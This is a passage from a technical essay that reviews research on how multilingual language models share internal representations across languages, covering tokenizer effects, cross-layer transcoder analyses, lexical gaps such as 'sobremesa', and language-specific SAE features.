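*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, follows this process in models that the researchers trained. The main models are GPT-2-style, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. Another model had no English in its training text. Every model used the same tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 119,547 tokens and was trained on equal amounts of all five languages.

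The researchers studied these models with cross-layer transcoders, the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude. Where an SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the vector that enters a layer's neurons and predicts what the neurons will add to it. In the cross-layer version, a feature that becomes active in one layer can contribute to the predictions for that layer and every later one:

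z_i = ReLU(E_i h_i + b_i)

m_k = D₀ₖ z₀ + D₁ₖ z₁ + … + Dₖₖ zₖ + c_k

Here h_i is the vector entering the neurons of layer i, z_i lists the strengths of the features there, and m_k is the predicted output of layer k's neurons. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts E, D, b and c. The matrix D₀ₖ turns the features of layer 0 into their contribution to m_k, so one feature for smallness can cover several layers, whereas separate SAEs might need a copy in each.

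The researchers then draw a graph of how strongly each feature affects later ones, and keep only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the answer. They hold the model's attention pattern fixed to make this calculation possible, so the graphs can show what happens after the pieces of a word come together, but not what determines which pieces the model joins. They also required their dictionaries to explain only about 70% of the variation in the neurons' output before training stopped, so a fair amount of the computation may be missing.

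For every mixture of languages, the middle layers were multilingual and the layers on either side were more language-specific. This was true even of the model without English, whose language entropy peaked in layers 5 and 6. When a word was a single token in each language, some matching between languages happened as early as layer 0.

### Is the shared space a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a "fundamental architectural property". The model without English supports the narrower claim that sharing does not need one dominant language. All the 12-layer models have the same architecture, so comparing them cannot show what the architecture contributes.

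The researchers also trained four-layer models on simple translated stories, and the results count against the general claim. Entropy was about the same in every layer instead of rising and falling. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. That is plausible, but these models differed from the others in both training text and depth, so either could be responsible.

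The training text could also produce feature sharing without requiring a particular architecture. French and German share an alphabet and many words, and web pages in all these languages cover many of the same topics. A better test would keep the text fixed and vary only the architecture, or keep the architecture fixed and use languages whose texts share neither script nor subject matter.

The amount of training text in a language affects whether it uses the shared features. For the prompt asking for the opposite of "men", most languages activated a group of features for men and women. In Arabic, this group was missing when the training text was 90% English but appeared when it was 50% English. The layered pattern may be much the same in every mixture, but an Arabic prompt can still fail to activate features that an English one does.

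An appendix seems to offer more evidence of this kind, but its figures do not fit the definition given for them. It reports that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text rose from 20% to 90%, and suggests that the training text partly drives the sharing. A feature counts as belonging to a language if at least half of the passages on which it is active are in that language. Two languages could then share a feature only if each accounted for exactly half of those passages, so an overlap of 77% should be practically impossible. The researchers may have computed something other than what they describe.

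### Why Arabic did worse

A tokenizer trained on equal amounts of Arabic and English text still split Arabic words into more pieces, with an average of 1.97 tokens per word (its fertility) against 1.53 for English. The splits also matched morphemes less closely in Arabic, which scored 0.10 against 0.42 for English on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers counted 89% of the Arabic fragments as having no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones.

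In examples from Harrasse and colleagues, the tokenizer splits "reading" into "read" and "ing", so the first piece already carries most of the meaning. It splits the Arabic "al-radar" ("the radar") into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first piece joins the article to one letter of the noun, and the other two could belong to many words. They conclude that the model has to use layers 0 to 3 to put Arabic words back together.

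Combining the tokens into a word may take more layers than the estimated 0 to 3. These models learn a separate vector for each position, and Busigin and Pinter found that models of this type need five to ten layers even for English, a range that would extend well past the middle of a 12-layer model. However, the two studies used different methods, and the estimate of layers 0 to 3 comes from inspecting a few graphs. Busigin and Pinter also built a classifier that recognizes from early activity whether a model has combined a word's tokens, and applying it to these Arabic words would be a good way to resolve the question.

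Harrasse and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to Arabic itself rather than to an unfair share of the vocabulary. Using tokenizers specific to each language, they calculated fertility ratios between 0.96 and 1.06 for all five languages, so Arabic seems to have lost little by sharing a tokenizer. Arabic attaches articles, conjunctions and pronouns to its words, which creates many written forms, so the same number of vocabulary entries covers less of its text. Arabic might still gain from having more entries.

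The evidence that fragmentation causes wrong answers is weaker. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Football, cycling, baseball are all", where the next word should be "sports". In the model trained on equal amounts of each language, only the Arabic version failed, and the researchers corrected it by strengthening a group of features that promote words for sports. They also corrected the answer to a prompt asking for the opposite of "men" by strengthening the features for men and women and weakening those that copy "men" from the prompt.

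These corrections show that the late layers can produce the right Arabic word. They are weak evidence of why the model failed, since strengthening features that promote "sports" should produce that word whatever the original problem was. The researchers also tried strengths from 1 to 30 until they found one that worked. Restoring the missing features at the strength they reach in English would be a stricter test.

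They also measured how strongly the vectors for individual tokens point toward the features needed for the answer, and found weaker links in languages with more fragmented words. That result is almost unavoidable, because the vector for "ad" cannot point toward radar, even if the model recognizes the whole word perfectly two layers later. A better measurement would use the vector at the word's last token, after the model has combined the pieces.

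Further training on one language changed feature directions most in layer 11, the last layer, and hardly at all in layer 0. If reassembling words from their tokens were the main obstacle, one might expect the training to change the early layers instead.

One way to reconcile these results is that a model can improve somewhere other than where it was failing. Further training did not change the tokenizer, and changes near the output are often the easiest way to improve next-word prediction. The logit lens also suggested that reassembly had improved in Arabic and German, though it had become worse in Chinese. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the late changes carried back to the early layers. Information moves only forward through the layers while a model processes text, so the training must have changed both the early and late layers.

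All of this evidence comes from one tokenizer. Arabic also differs from English in script, grammar and much else, so we can only measure the effect of tokenization by changing how the text is split while keeping the language the same.

### Thirty-nine models with different tokenizers

Von Rad and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each, 23 on a single language and 16 on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, but the number of languages sharing it was 419, 20, five or two, depending on the tokenizer.

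The 419-language tokenizer follows the design used in *ATLAS*, the study of multilingual training, and has few tokens for each language. Von Rad and colleagues call it "starved" and the five-language tokenizer "fair". When they built the fair tokenizer, they corrected for differences in how many bytes each script needs. An Arabic sentence takes about 1.6 times as many bytes as its English translation, so training the tokenizer on equal numbers of bytes would have given it less Arabic content than English.

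Alignment, as measured by MEXA, improved most in layers 0 to 8 of the 16. The later layers were well aligned with every tokenizer. This may explain why an earlier study of vocabulary allocation, which examined only the output layer, found no effect on matching sentences across languages. The fair tokenizer's advantage appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and lasted until training ended at 30 billion.

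For English and German, each step toward fewer languages brought high alignment forward by one layer. The table also gives the results for transfer, which are averages over the four language pairs:

| Languages sharing the vocabulary | First layer with English-German alignment of 0.90 | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
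| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Other languages did not improve as consistently. French alignment changed little from the 20-language tokenizer to the five-language one, and Chinese alignment fell from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese. Extra vocabulary entries then go to multi-character strings, which may help alignment less than whole words do in German.

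The logit lens showed a similar shift. Given a question about the capital of France, models with the fair tokenizer favored the right answer at an earlier layer than models with the starved one. On average, the models with the fair tokenizer reached their final token 0.2 to 2 layers earlier, depending on the language and task. This is consistent with the idea that larger pieces leave the early layers less to reassemble, although the researchers did not measure reassembly itself.

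### Do the languages use the same neurons for a fact?

Two sentences can have similar vectors even if the model stores what it knows about them in different places. To test this, von Rad and colleagues took facts that a model knew in both languages and found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each. They excluded answers spelled the same in both languages, such as "Paris". Then they switched off one set of neurons at a time and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer.

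Many neurons help with facts in general, so the researchers subtracted the drop from switching off neurons that belong to a different fact:

sharing = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

For a question in Arabic, d_own is the drop after switching off the neurons found with the Arabic question, and d_cross is the drop after switching off the neurons found with the English question. The two b values are the drops for a different fact.

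Suppose the Arabic neurons for this fact cause a drop of 6 and the Arabic neurons for another fact cause a drop of 4. The part specific to this fact is 6 − 4 = 2. If the English neurons for the same two facts cause drops of 4.6 and 4, the specific part is 0.6, and sharing is 0.6/2 = 0.3. Without subtracting the other fact's drop, sharing would be 4.6/6 = 0.77, far too high. This correction is just as important in the real models, where neurons for a different fact caused drops of 3 to 7, while 100 random neurons caused a drop of less than 0.02.

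Sharing rose from 0.10 to 0.33 in Arabic, from 0.34 to 0.56 in French and from 0.51 to 0.61 in German when the two-language tokenizers replaced the starved one. Chinese improved little. Even with its own two-language tokenizer, Arabic only reached about the level French had with the starved one.

These figures are ratios, and the German one rose because its denominator fell. With the better tokenizer, switching off either set of neurons did less damage in German, but the German neurons lost more of their effect than the English ones. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the model relied more on shared neurons in absolute terms. It could also mean that facts became harder to damage by removing any 100 neurons.

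### Better tokens or just a better model?

A tokenizer that makes shorter sequences fits more text into the same number of tokens. Models with the fair tokenizer processed 20% to 48% more text than those with the starved one, depending on the language, and they also predicted text better. The gains in alignment and sharing might therefore come from a better model rather than from better tokens.

Von Rad and colleagues took 80 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, and fitted

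score = a + β log(allocation) + γ (quality)

The score is either alignment or sharing, and each language pair has its own value of a. The coefficient β estimates how vocabulary allocation affects the score when models are of equal quality. The quality measures tried were prediction error and factual accuracy in the language paired with English.

Correcting for quality reduced β for alignment from 0.33 to between 0.24 and 0.26, so about three quarters of the effect remained. For the sharing of factual neurons, β fell from 0.116 to between 0.055 and 0.077, about half to two thirds of its original value. In a separate comparison of checkpoint pairs with nearly the same factual accuracy, the fair tokenizer raised sharing by 0.120 in Arabic and by about 0.055 in French and German, with no gain in Chinese.

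The effect on alignment looks reliable, and the effect on shared neurons is probably real but smaller than in the raw figures. All the confidence intervals exclude zero, but they are likely too narrow because the 80 checkpoints come from only 16 training runs, and checkpoints from the same model provide much less information than independent models would. Von Rad and colleagues treat the analysis as a robustness check rather than proof.

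### Why transfer did not follow

If English and Arabic use more of the same neurons, one would expect English text to do more for the model's Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues compared the bilingual models with models that had read the same amount of the target language and nothing else:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

L is the prediction error on new text in the target language. The researchers measured it per byte because the tokenizers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a French model has an error of 0.800 and an English-French model has an error of 0.796, transfer is 0.5%. Transfer is negative when adding the second language increases the error.

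English text helped French, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four tokenizers. On average, transfer from English was slightly negative. It was best with the starved tokenizer, but the differences between tokenizers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Text in each of the other languages harmed English, again with no clear effect of the tokenizer (p = 0.07).

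The study found no effect of a better tokenizer on transfer from English, but it could have missed an effect about as large as the average transfer. That average is only −0.55%, and the uncertainty on each average is about half a percentage point. Still, alignment and sharing increased a great deal, and there is no sign that transfer increased with them.

Better tokenizers still improved the models' predictions in every language pair and generally raised their scores on other tests. The formula is designed to exclude this benefit by comparing models with the same tokenizer. Models do better on Arabic when it has more tokens of its own, but apparently not because they learn more about Arabic from English.

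One possible reason is that English text may teach the model something useful for Arabic but also leave less room for Arabic in the same billion parameters. If the model is short of room, this could hide the benefit of shared features in the measured transfer. The balance might be different in a larger model.

Another explanation is that transfer could add little for these languages. The researchers compared the models after about 11 billion tokens in the target language, and transfer had fallen until about 8 to 10 billion. French and Chinese have so much text that a model can learn them mostly from that text, whereas Yami has only 335,000 tokens. The study used only high-resource languages to keep text quality similar, which was sensible, but those are the languages where transfer matters least.

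Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the gap between scripts is not an artifact of the tokenizer, since Arabic and Chinese stayed behind German and French even with large vocabularies. That seems right for these models, but calling the gap an effect of script is harder to justify. Each group has only two language pairs, and Arabic and Chinese differ from English in ancestry, grammar and subject matter as well as script. The researchers call the gap between the groups descriptive for this reason. Training the same kind of model on Serbian in either Cyrillic or Latin script would separate these explanations much better.

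They also trained each configuration only once, at a single size and always with English as one of the languages. The pattern was similar in four language pairs, so the alignment result is less likely to be due to chance. This similarity is weaker evidence for the transfer result, because the differences there are small enough that a second run might rank the tokenizers differently.

### Forcing the languages together

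Transfer might not improve until alignment is increased in some other way. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, 2026) directly trained for alignment in XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters. An encoder reads a whole text at once, including the words after each position, and produces vectors for tasks such as classification instead of continuing the text.

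The researchers gave XLM-R additional training on German-English, English-Kazakh, Japanese-Kazakh, or Korean-Kazakh translations. A sentence objective brought the vectors of translations closer together and pushed those of unrelated sentences apart. A token objective did something similar for tokens from the two sentences. They also used XLM-R's ordinary training task, filling in missing words, and tried every combination of the three objectives.

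Next, they trained the models on English examples of two tasks, labeling each word's part of speech and identifying the topic of a sentence, and tested them in nine other languages. In one version, they trained only a final layer on top of the frozen encoder, and in the other they trained everything. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each objective used alone. The ranges cover the four language pairs, and the numbers in brackets are the accuracies without additional training.

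| Additional training | Parts of speech, frozen (63%) | Parts of speech, full (72%) | Topics, frozen (72%) | Topics, full (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning sentences | +1 to +4 | +1 to +2 | +10 to +15 | −1 to 0 |
| Aligning tokens | −9 to +1 | −3 to +1 | −20 to −6 | −4 to −2 |
| Filling in words | +6 to +10 | −2 to +2 | −4 to +2 | 0 to +1 |

Aligning sentences helped greatly with identifying topics while the encoder stayed frozen, but the best result, about 87%, only matched full training without alignment. The advantage disappeared once the researchers trained the whole model. For parts of speech, the largest gains came from filling in words, which is not an alignment objective.

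Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, the changes to a model's weights that would reduce its error fastest. For part-of-speech labeling, the gradient was often nearly at a right angle to the alignment gradient, and sometimes pointed partly the other way. For topic labeling, the two gradients pointed in somewhat more similar directions. So training that improves alignment may do little for a task that requires different changes to the weights.

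The right angles alone are not informative, because two random directions among millions of weights are almost always close to a right angle, so unrelated objectives would produce them too. The difference between the tasks is informative, because unrelated objectives would explain a lack of benefit but not a 20-point loss in topic accuracy. That loss suggests that the token objective damaged something the classifier needed.

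Veitsman and colleagues use "transfer" differently from von Rad and colleagues. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on an English task and tested it in Kazakh or Hindi, while von Rad and colleagues measured how much English text helped a model learn another language from scratch. The experiments had similar outcomes despite this difference, which makes it more credible that alignment alone is a poor guide to transfer. But Veitsman and colleagues tested only one encoder and did not control for how it divides each language into tokens.

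### Designing tokens for sharing

Even with a better Hausa vocabulary, "ci" and its English equivalent "eat" have different vocabulary entries, so the model has to learn from scratch that they are related. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, give both words the same entry, so they start from the same vector. They began with an English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, kept the 66% that were whole words, and translated each one with Google Translate. Each language also has its own tokens for whatever remains, and the model adds a vector that identifies the language.

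On average, 61% of the final tokens had a counterpart in other languages. The researchers trained two encoders on text from 13 low-resource languages, one with these tokenizers and one with a single ordinary tokenizer. The first setup lowered average fertility from 1.89 to 1.57, close to the 1.52 of tokenizers each made for one language. In Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea written in the same non-Latin script as Amharic, fertility fell from 2.61 to 1.83.

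The representations also became more similar across languages. The error rate for finding translations with sentence vectors improved clearly, from 84% to 74%, but remained high. On tests of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, average scores rose by only 0.7 to 1.3 points out of 100.

A better test of transfer is to exclude the tested language from the task's training examples. In this test, the parallel tokenizers raised the hate speech score from 37.3 to 40.7 and one of the emotion scores from 15.0 to 19.7. The sentiment score rose by less than a point, and the other emotion score fell slightly. These results are some evidence of improved transfer, in languages where transfer matters more than it does in German or French.

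The cause of the improvement is unclear. The parallel tokenizers give related words a common vector, but they also produce shorter sequences and indicate the input language to the model. The researchers also trained the two models with different learning rates. Repeating the experiment with translations matched to the wrong words would show whether the common vectors matter, because the number of tokens per word would stay the same.

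Separate lists also avoid some false matches. "Burro" means donkey in Spanish and butter in Italian, and an ordinary multilingual tokenizer may give both the same token, while parallel tokenizers can give them different ones. But parallel tokenizers also introduce mistakes. Fluent speakers checked 100 translated words in each of Minangkabau, Javanese and Sundanese and found 83% of them correct, so about one word in six would start out tied to the wrong English meaning.

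Another approach is to measure in advance how well the tokens of two languages correspond, which Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) call token alignability in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*. They run a statistical program, eflomal, on many translated sentences. It finds which tokens tend to appear in each other's translations, even when they look different. One score is the share of tokens with exactly one partner. If Arabic has five tokens for "marhaba" and English has one for "Hello", at most one of the five can have such a partner. The other score, which worked better, uses the program's estimate of how probable the whole set of matches is.

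Counting how often the same tokens occur in both languages can make related languages look unrelated when their scripts differ, as with Hindi and Urdu. In encoders with a byte-pair tokenizer, the absolute correlation between this overlap and transfer on part-of-speech labeling between different scripts was only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for eflomal's estimate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, however, the overlap of identical tokens was the better predictor, at 0.40 against 0.29.

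Hämmerl and colleagues compared different language pairs, while von Rad and colleagues kept the pair fixed and changed only the tokenizer, which better isolates its effect. They saw no effect on transfer. The two results can be reconciled because similar languages, such as Spanish and Italian, probably have tokens that match well, and their similarity would help transfer whatever the tokenizer. Alignability may be useful for choosing which languages to train together, but increasing it may not reliably improve transfer between two given languages.

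Eflomal's estimate also worked less consistently in larger models that generate text. It predicted representation alignment better than identical tokens did in Mistral 7B, but worse in Aya-23 8B and Llama 3 8B. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest using the estimate to build better tokenizers. Calculating it for every possible addition to a vocabulary would take too long, so they propose checking only a fraction of the candidates, perhaps a tenth.

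Parallel tokenizers depend on one-word translations. Al Kautsar and Koto treated translations of several words as invalid and tried to replace them. An English word that Javanese can express only with a phrase may therefore share no token with its Javanese equivalent. The list of words to translate is in English, so it also leaves out Javanese words that English can express only with a phrase.

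## Words and categories that other languages lack

A language model can use the same feature to represent "eat" and its Hausa equivalent. But English has no single word that could share a feature in this way with "sobremesa", the Spanish word for time spent talking at the table after a meal. When two languages differ like this, low overlap between their features may be correct, so we need to know how much sharing to expect before we treat low overlap as a failure.

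### What full sharing would look like

*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts text that resists translation into 13 types, including puns, idioms and religious references. Four kinds of difference between languages matter most for shared features.

Some things are known mainly in one culture, such as the Nara period of Japanese history. English has a name for it, but many English speakers couldn't say when it was. With full sharing, the Japanese and English names would activate the same features, perhaps for Japan, the eighth century and an imperial court. If the English name activated only a general feature for historical periods, the model could use facts about the Nara period when processing Japanese but not when processing English.

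A lexical gap occurs when one language has a single word for a concept and another does not. English, for example, has no single word for the Spanish "sobremesa" (conversation at the table after a meal) or the Japanese "komorebi" (sunlight filtering through trees). With no equivalent word available, feature sharing should be tested by comparing the word with a description of it. If sharing is complete, "sobremesa" activates the same features for meaning as "conversation at the table after a meal".

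A word can also be more specific than its translation. Chinese uses 叔叔 (shūshu) for a father's younger brother, 伯伯 (bóbo) for his older brother and 舅舅 (jiùjiu) for a mother's brother, while English calls them all "uncle". Suppose "uncle" activates ten features, and "shūshu" activates the same ten plus one for the father's side and one for being younger. The Jaccard overlap is 10/12 = 0.83. We should want this score, because an overlap of 1 would mean the model had lost the difference between the uncles.

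Finally, one grammar may require a distinction that another leaves out. A Japanese speaker asking "are you going?" has to choose between a polite and a casual verb form. Turkish past-tense verbs distinguish what the speaker witnessed ("geldi", he came) from what the speaker heard or inferred ("gelmiş", he apparently came). Linguists call markers like "-miş" evidentials. English requires a choice between "a dog" and "the dog" that Russian does not. If features were fully shared across languages, a feature for hearsay would respond to "gelmiş" and to the English "apparently", but not to a plain "he came".

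Translating "he came" into Turkish requires information that may not be in the English sentence. A model with perfectly shared features could still choose the wrong verb ending because it failed to infer the context.

### A concept without a word

A model doesn't need a special feature for every untranslatable word, since it may be able to combine features it already has. As a simplified example, suppose "sobremesa" equally activates three features, for conversation, meals and the time after something, and that their directions are at right angles. Its vector then has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the vector for a word that activates only the conversation feature. No single English word matches "sobremesa" well, even though the model uses all three features in English too.

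Bremerman and colleagues provide some evidence that models can express such combinations. They had a language model write 1,300 Spanish and 1,300 Japanese sentences containing something hard to translate, then translate each one into English in seven ways. In one example, the model translated "una sobremesa larga" without special instructions as "a long after-dinner conversation", which gives most of the meaning.

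Bilingual annotators who ranked the translations preferred, on average, those that added an explanation, such as a note that "sobremesa" is a Spanish custom. This suggests that a short paraphrase can give the basic meaning but leave out what a Spanish speaker understands about the occasion from the word. Lexical gaps can also be hard to separate from cultural differences. Bremerman and colleagues use "sobremesa" as an example of a word with no equivalent but classify the sentence containing it under customs.

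### Emotion words in Korean and English

Gap words, which have no single-word equivalent in another language, may combine the meanings of several words in that language. If so, they should be less similar to their nearest neighbor there than ordinary words are. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) tested this on Korean and English adjectives for emotions. A hand-built dictionary supplied 209 Korean and 235 English words with a translation, plus 19 Korean and 27 English gap words.

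The researchers put each word into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and recorded the model's vector for the word. If the tokenizer split the word, they averaged the vectors of its tokens. They tested 19 combinations of model and layer and kept the ten that best separated true translations from mismatched pairs. All ten came from two families of Korean-English models, EXAONE and Kanana.

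Raw cosine is a poor guide to the nearest neighbor, because some words are close to almost everything. Jung and colleagues used a corrected score, called CSLS:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest words in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. If x and y have a cosine of 0.6 and both averages are 0.4, the score is 0.4. If both averages are 0.55, the score is 0.1, because x and y are hardly closer to each other than to their nearest words on average. A word whose meaning lies between several English words therefore tends to score low.

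The researchers repeated the comparison in 4,000 versions of the vector space for each language, varying the model, the layer, the mathematical treatment of the vectors and the random sample of words. Gap words had weaker matches than ordinary words in 94% of these versions for Korean and 97% for English.

They then trained a classifier on the scores to predict whether a word was a gap. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, the classifier gave the gap word the higher probability 81% of the time in Korean and 76% in English, compared with 50% for guessing. At the chosen threshold, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones. It missed "lovesick" and a Korean word with two meanings, only one of which English lacks.

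The classifier found nearly every gap, but it also flagged many ordinary words. Jung and colleagues describe its precision as moderate, and the other figures can be used to calculate an upper limit. To rank 19% of the Korean pairs wrongly while missing only one gap, the classifier must have flagged at least about 30 ordinary Korean words. The same calculation gives about 50 for English. At best, little more than a third of the flagged words were real gaps. The classifier is still useful for deciding which words a bilingual expert should check, which is the purpose Jung and colleagues propose.

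The vectors are also only a rough guide to meaning. An ordinary word's exact equivalent, when it had one, was its nearest neighbor only about 42% of the time. The selection of models and layers may have exaggerated the difference, since it favored those in which ordinary words were close to their translations. Gap words might also be rarer or have more tokens than ordinary words, which could weaken their matches regardless of meaning. Comparing words with similar frequency and token count would help rule this out.

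Even if the difference is entirely due to meaning, it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept in the other language. A gap word made only of shared features would also match any one word in that language weakly, as in the "sobremesa" example. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing each gap word with its description in the other language.

Lexical gaps seem to cause errors. Jung and colleagues cite a 2022 study of family terms in which translation programs distorted English sentences containing words like "brother" more than other sentences. Korean, for instance, has different words for older and younger brothers. Jung and colleagues also cite evidence that gaps make models worse at answering questions in other languages, especially languages very different from English.

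### Content words and grammatical words

Llama-2's middle layers favored the English word "flower" before the model produced its Chinese translation. If models always select an English word first, a word with no English equivalent should be hard to write. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined this pattern in whole sentences by applying the logit lens to Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27b as the models wrote French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

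As Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers favored "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. For a broader test, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in an earlier layer. It often had for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama it seldom had for determiners and prepositions.

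The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret because no Mandarin word is spelled like its English translation, whereas the Dutch word for "water" is also "water". An English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, the most multilingual of the four.

The difference between content and grammatical words agrees with what Harrasse and colleagues found in much smaller models, where the circuits for determiners and prepositions stayed largely language-specific. One reason may be that grammatical words often depend on facts about a single language. To choose between "le" and "la", a model needs the gender of the French noun, which the English "the" doesn't indicate.

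But part of the difference could come from the test, which relies on finding an English equivalent. Grammatical words often don't have a clear one. "Du" can mean "of the", "from the" or "some", so an English stage would be easy to miss. The logit lens could also fail to reveal a shared feature for definiteness if that feature didn't strongly raise the probability of the token "the".

Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward a topic by adding a vector to their activity. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models make important decisions in a space close to English. This fits the privileged place of English in Claude, though English vectors might also work better because these models represent English topics more precisely.

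To study lexical gaps, we would need to run the same test on words like "sobremesa", the Spanish word for conversation at the table after a meal. Schut and colleagues chose 72 topics that have names in all five languages, such as animals and thermodynamics, and their measure cannot score a word without an English equivalent. If the model builds "sobremesa" from shared features, the middle layers might favor "conversation", "meal" or "after". If they favored only unrelated English words until the Spanish word appeared, the model would be more likely to have a language-specific representation.

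### Features for one language or one culture

A feature that researchers label "Korean" might respond to the Korean language, to Korean culture or to both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues searched for such features with a version of LAPE, the entropy method that Hsieh and Lian applied to Yami. They mainly studied Llama 3.2 1B and also ran tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Of about two million SAE features in the Llama model, 540 were each specific to one of 15 languages.

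One Korean feature in layer 12 was active in 995 of the 997 Korean sentences from FLORES+. A language model described it, based on the passages where it was strongest, as a feature for King Sejong, the fifteenth-century ruler under whom Hangul, the Korean alphabet, was invented. But its strongest response was to an Italian sentence, "Il re Sejong fu il quarto re della dinasta Joseon". The next seven strongest responses were to sentences about Sejong or Hangul in Korean, Italian, French, Japanese, Spanish, English and Thai.

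This feature seems to respond weakly to the Korean language in general and strongly to Korean history in any language. It looks language-specific because the method counts how often a feature is active and ignores how strongly. Only a few of the thousands of sentences were about Sejong, so they had almost no effect on the entropy. The feature's description was also misleading. A language model that used it to predict when the feature would be active found only 6% of the active examples.

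Other features follow the same pattern. A "Thai" feature responded most strongly to an Italian sentence about Thai invasions of Cambodia, and a "Hindi" feature to a French sentence about a Pakistani actress. A "Portuguese" feature responded to the name of Brazil in several languages. Andrylie and colleagues present these as examples of language-specific knowledge. I think they are more naturally seen as partly shared features, which let the model recognize in many languages a subject associated with one country.

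That is encouraging for things known mainly in one culture, but the evidence is limited. The eight strongest Sejong examples are all translations of two neighboring FLORES+ sentences. Sejong is also famous enough to appear in plenty of English text. A local festival described only in Korean might not activate any such feature in Italian.

Many language-specific features seem to help the model process their own language. Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing them mainly made the model worse at predicting text in that language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

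Models sometimes switch languages without being asked. A switch to Chinese may come from a feature for the Chinese language rather than from the need for a word that only Chinese has. In all five models tested in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Chinese-language feature grew stronger over the tokens before an unexpected switch. Subtracting it just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the feature for an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

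This shows that the language feature contributes to the switch, but not why the feature grew stronger. The need for a Chinese word could be one cause, and removing the feature would prevent the switch in that case too. If lexical gaps were responsible, switches should be more frequent just before a concept the current language has no single word for.

No published study seems to have traced the features or circuits a model uses for a single untranslatable word. The Sejong feature comes closest, but Sejong is a name that most languages borrow.

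Researchers could run such a study with existing tools. They could list the features active on "sobremesa" and compare them with those active on its English description, with an unrelated phrase as the lower reference point and a second Spanish description as the upper one. They could then copy the vector for "sobremesa" into an English prompt that asks for a definition. If the model wrote about talking after a meal, the vector must have carried the concept in a form the model can use in English.

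### Basic words in 81 languages

Even words with exact translations may relate to other words differently in each language. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) studied 196 basic concepts in 81 languages using two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R-large.

The researchers gave the encoders each word on its own and took the vector from the final layer. Within each language, they computed the similarity of every pair of concepts and ranked the pairs. They then compared the rankings between languages:

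d = 1 − ρ

Here ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two languages rank all the pairs in the same order. ρ increases if "sun" is closer to "moon" than to "fire" in both Dutch and Basque. This method can find shared structure that cosine similarity would miss, because it doesn't require vectors from different languages to point in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues found little shared structure. The average rank correlation was only about 0.09 in mBERT (d = 0.910) and 0.07 in XLM-R-large (d = 0.932), where d is one minus the correlation. Concepts they class as sociocultural matched better than those for nature and motion. In mBERT, d was 0.874 for the sociocultural group and 0.924 for nature and motion, and in XLM-R-large it was 0.922 and 0.977.

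The "sociocultural" group matches best, but it consists largely of numbers, colors, times, actions and properties such as "long" and "sharp". Family terms are in a different group. Numbers have a strict order that every language can express, which might explain some of the result. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether models share concepts like "sobremesa".

The low correlations may also come from the encoders rather than the languages. Final layers tend to be more language-specific than middle ones, and a word outside a sentence gives an encoder little information. The researchers excluded Javanese, in which more than half of the vectors duplicated others, but milder problems could remain in other languages with little training text. Wang and colleagues found that more distantly related languages differed more in every group of concepts, but their model did not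 include how much text each language had. They propose checking the results against human judgments of similarity, which would be the best way to distinguish differences between languages from weaknesses in the encoders.

### Four uses of xīnkǔ le

Hsieh and Lian argue that some concepts cannot be matched faithfully between languages. Their main example is the Mandarin phrase 辛苦了 (xīnkǔ le), which acknowledges that someone has worked hard. A manager might say it to an employee, one colleague to another, or a customer to someone providing a service. People also use it ironically. "Good job" is sometimes the right translation, but a customer would be more likely to thank a delivery driver than to say that.

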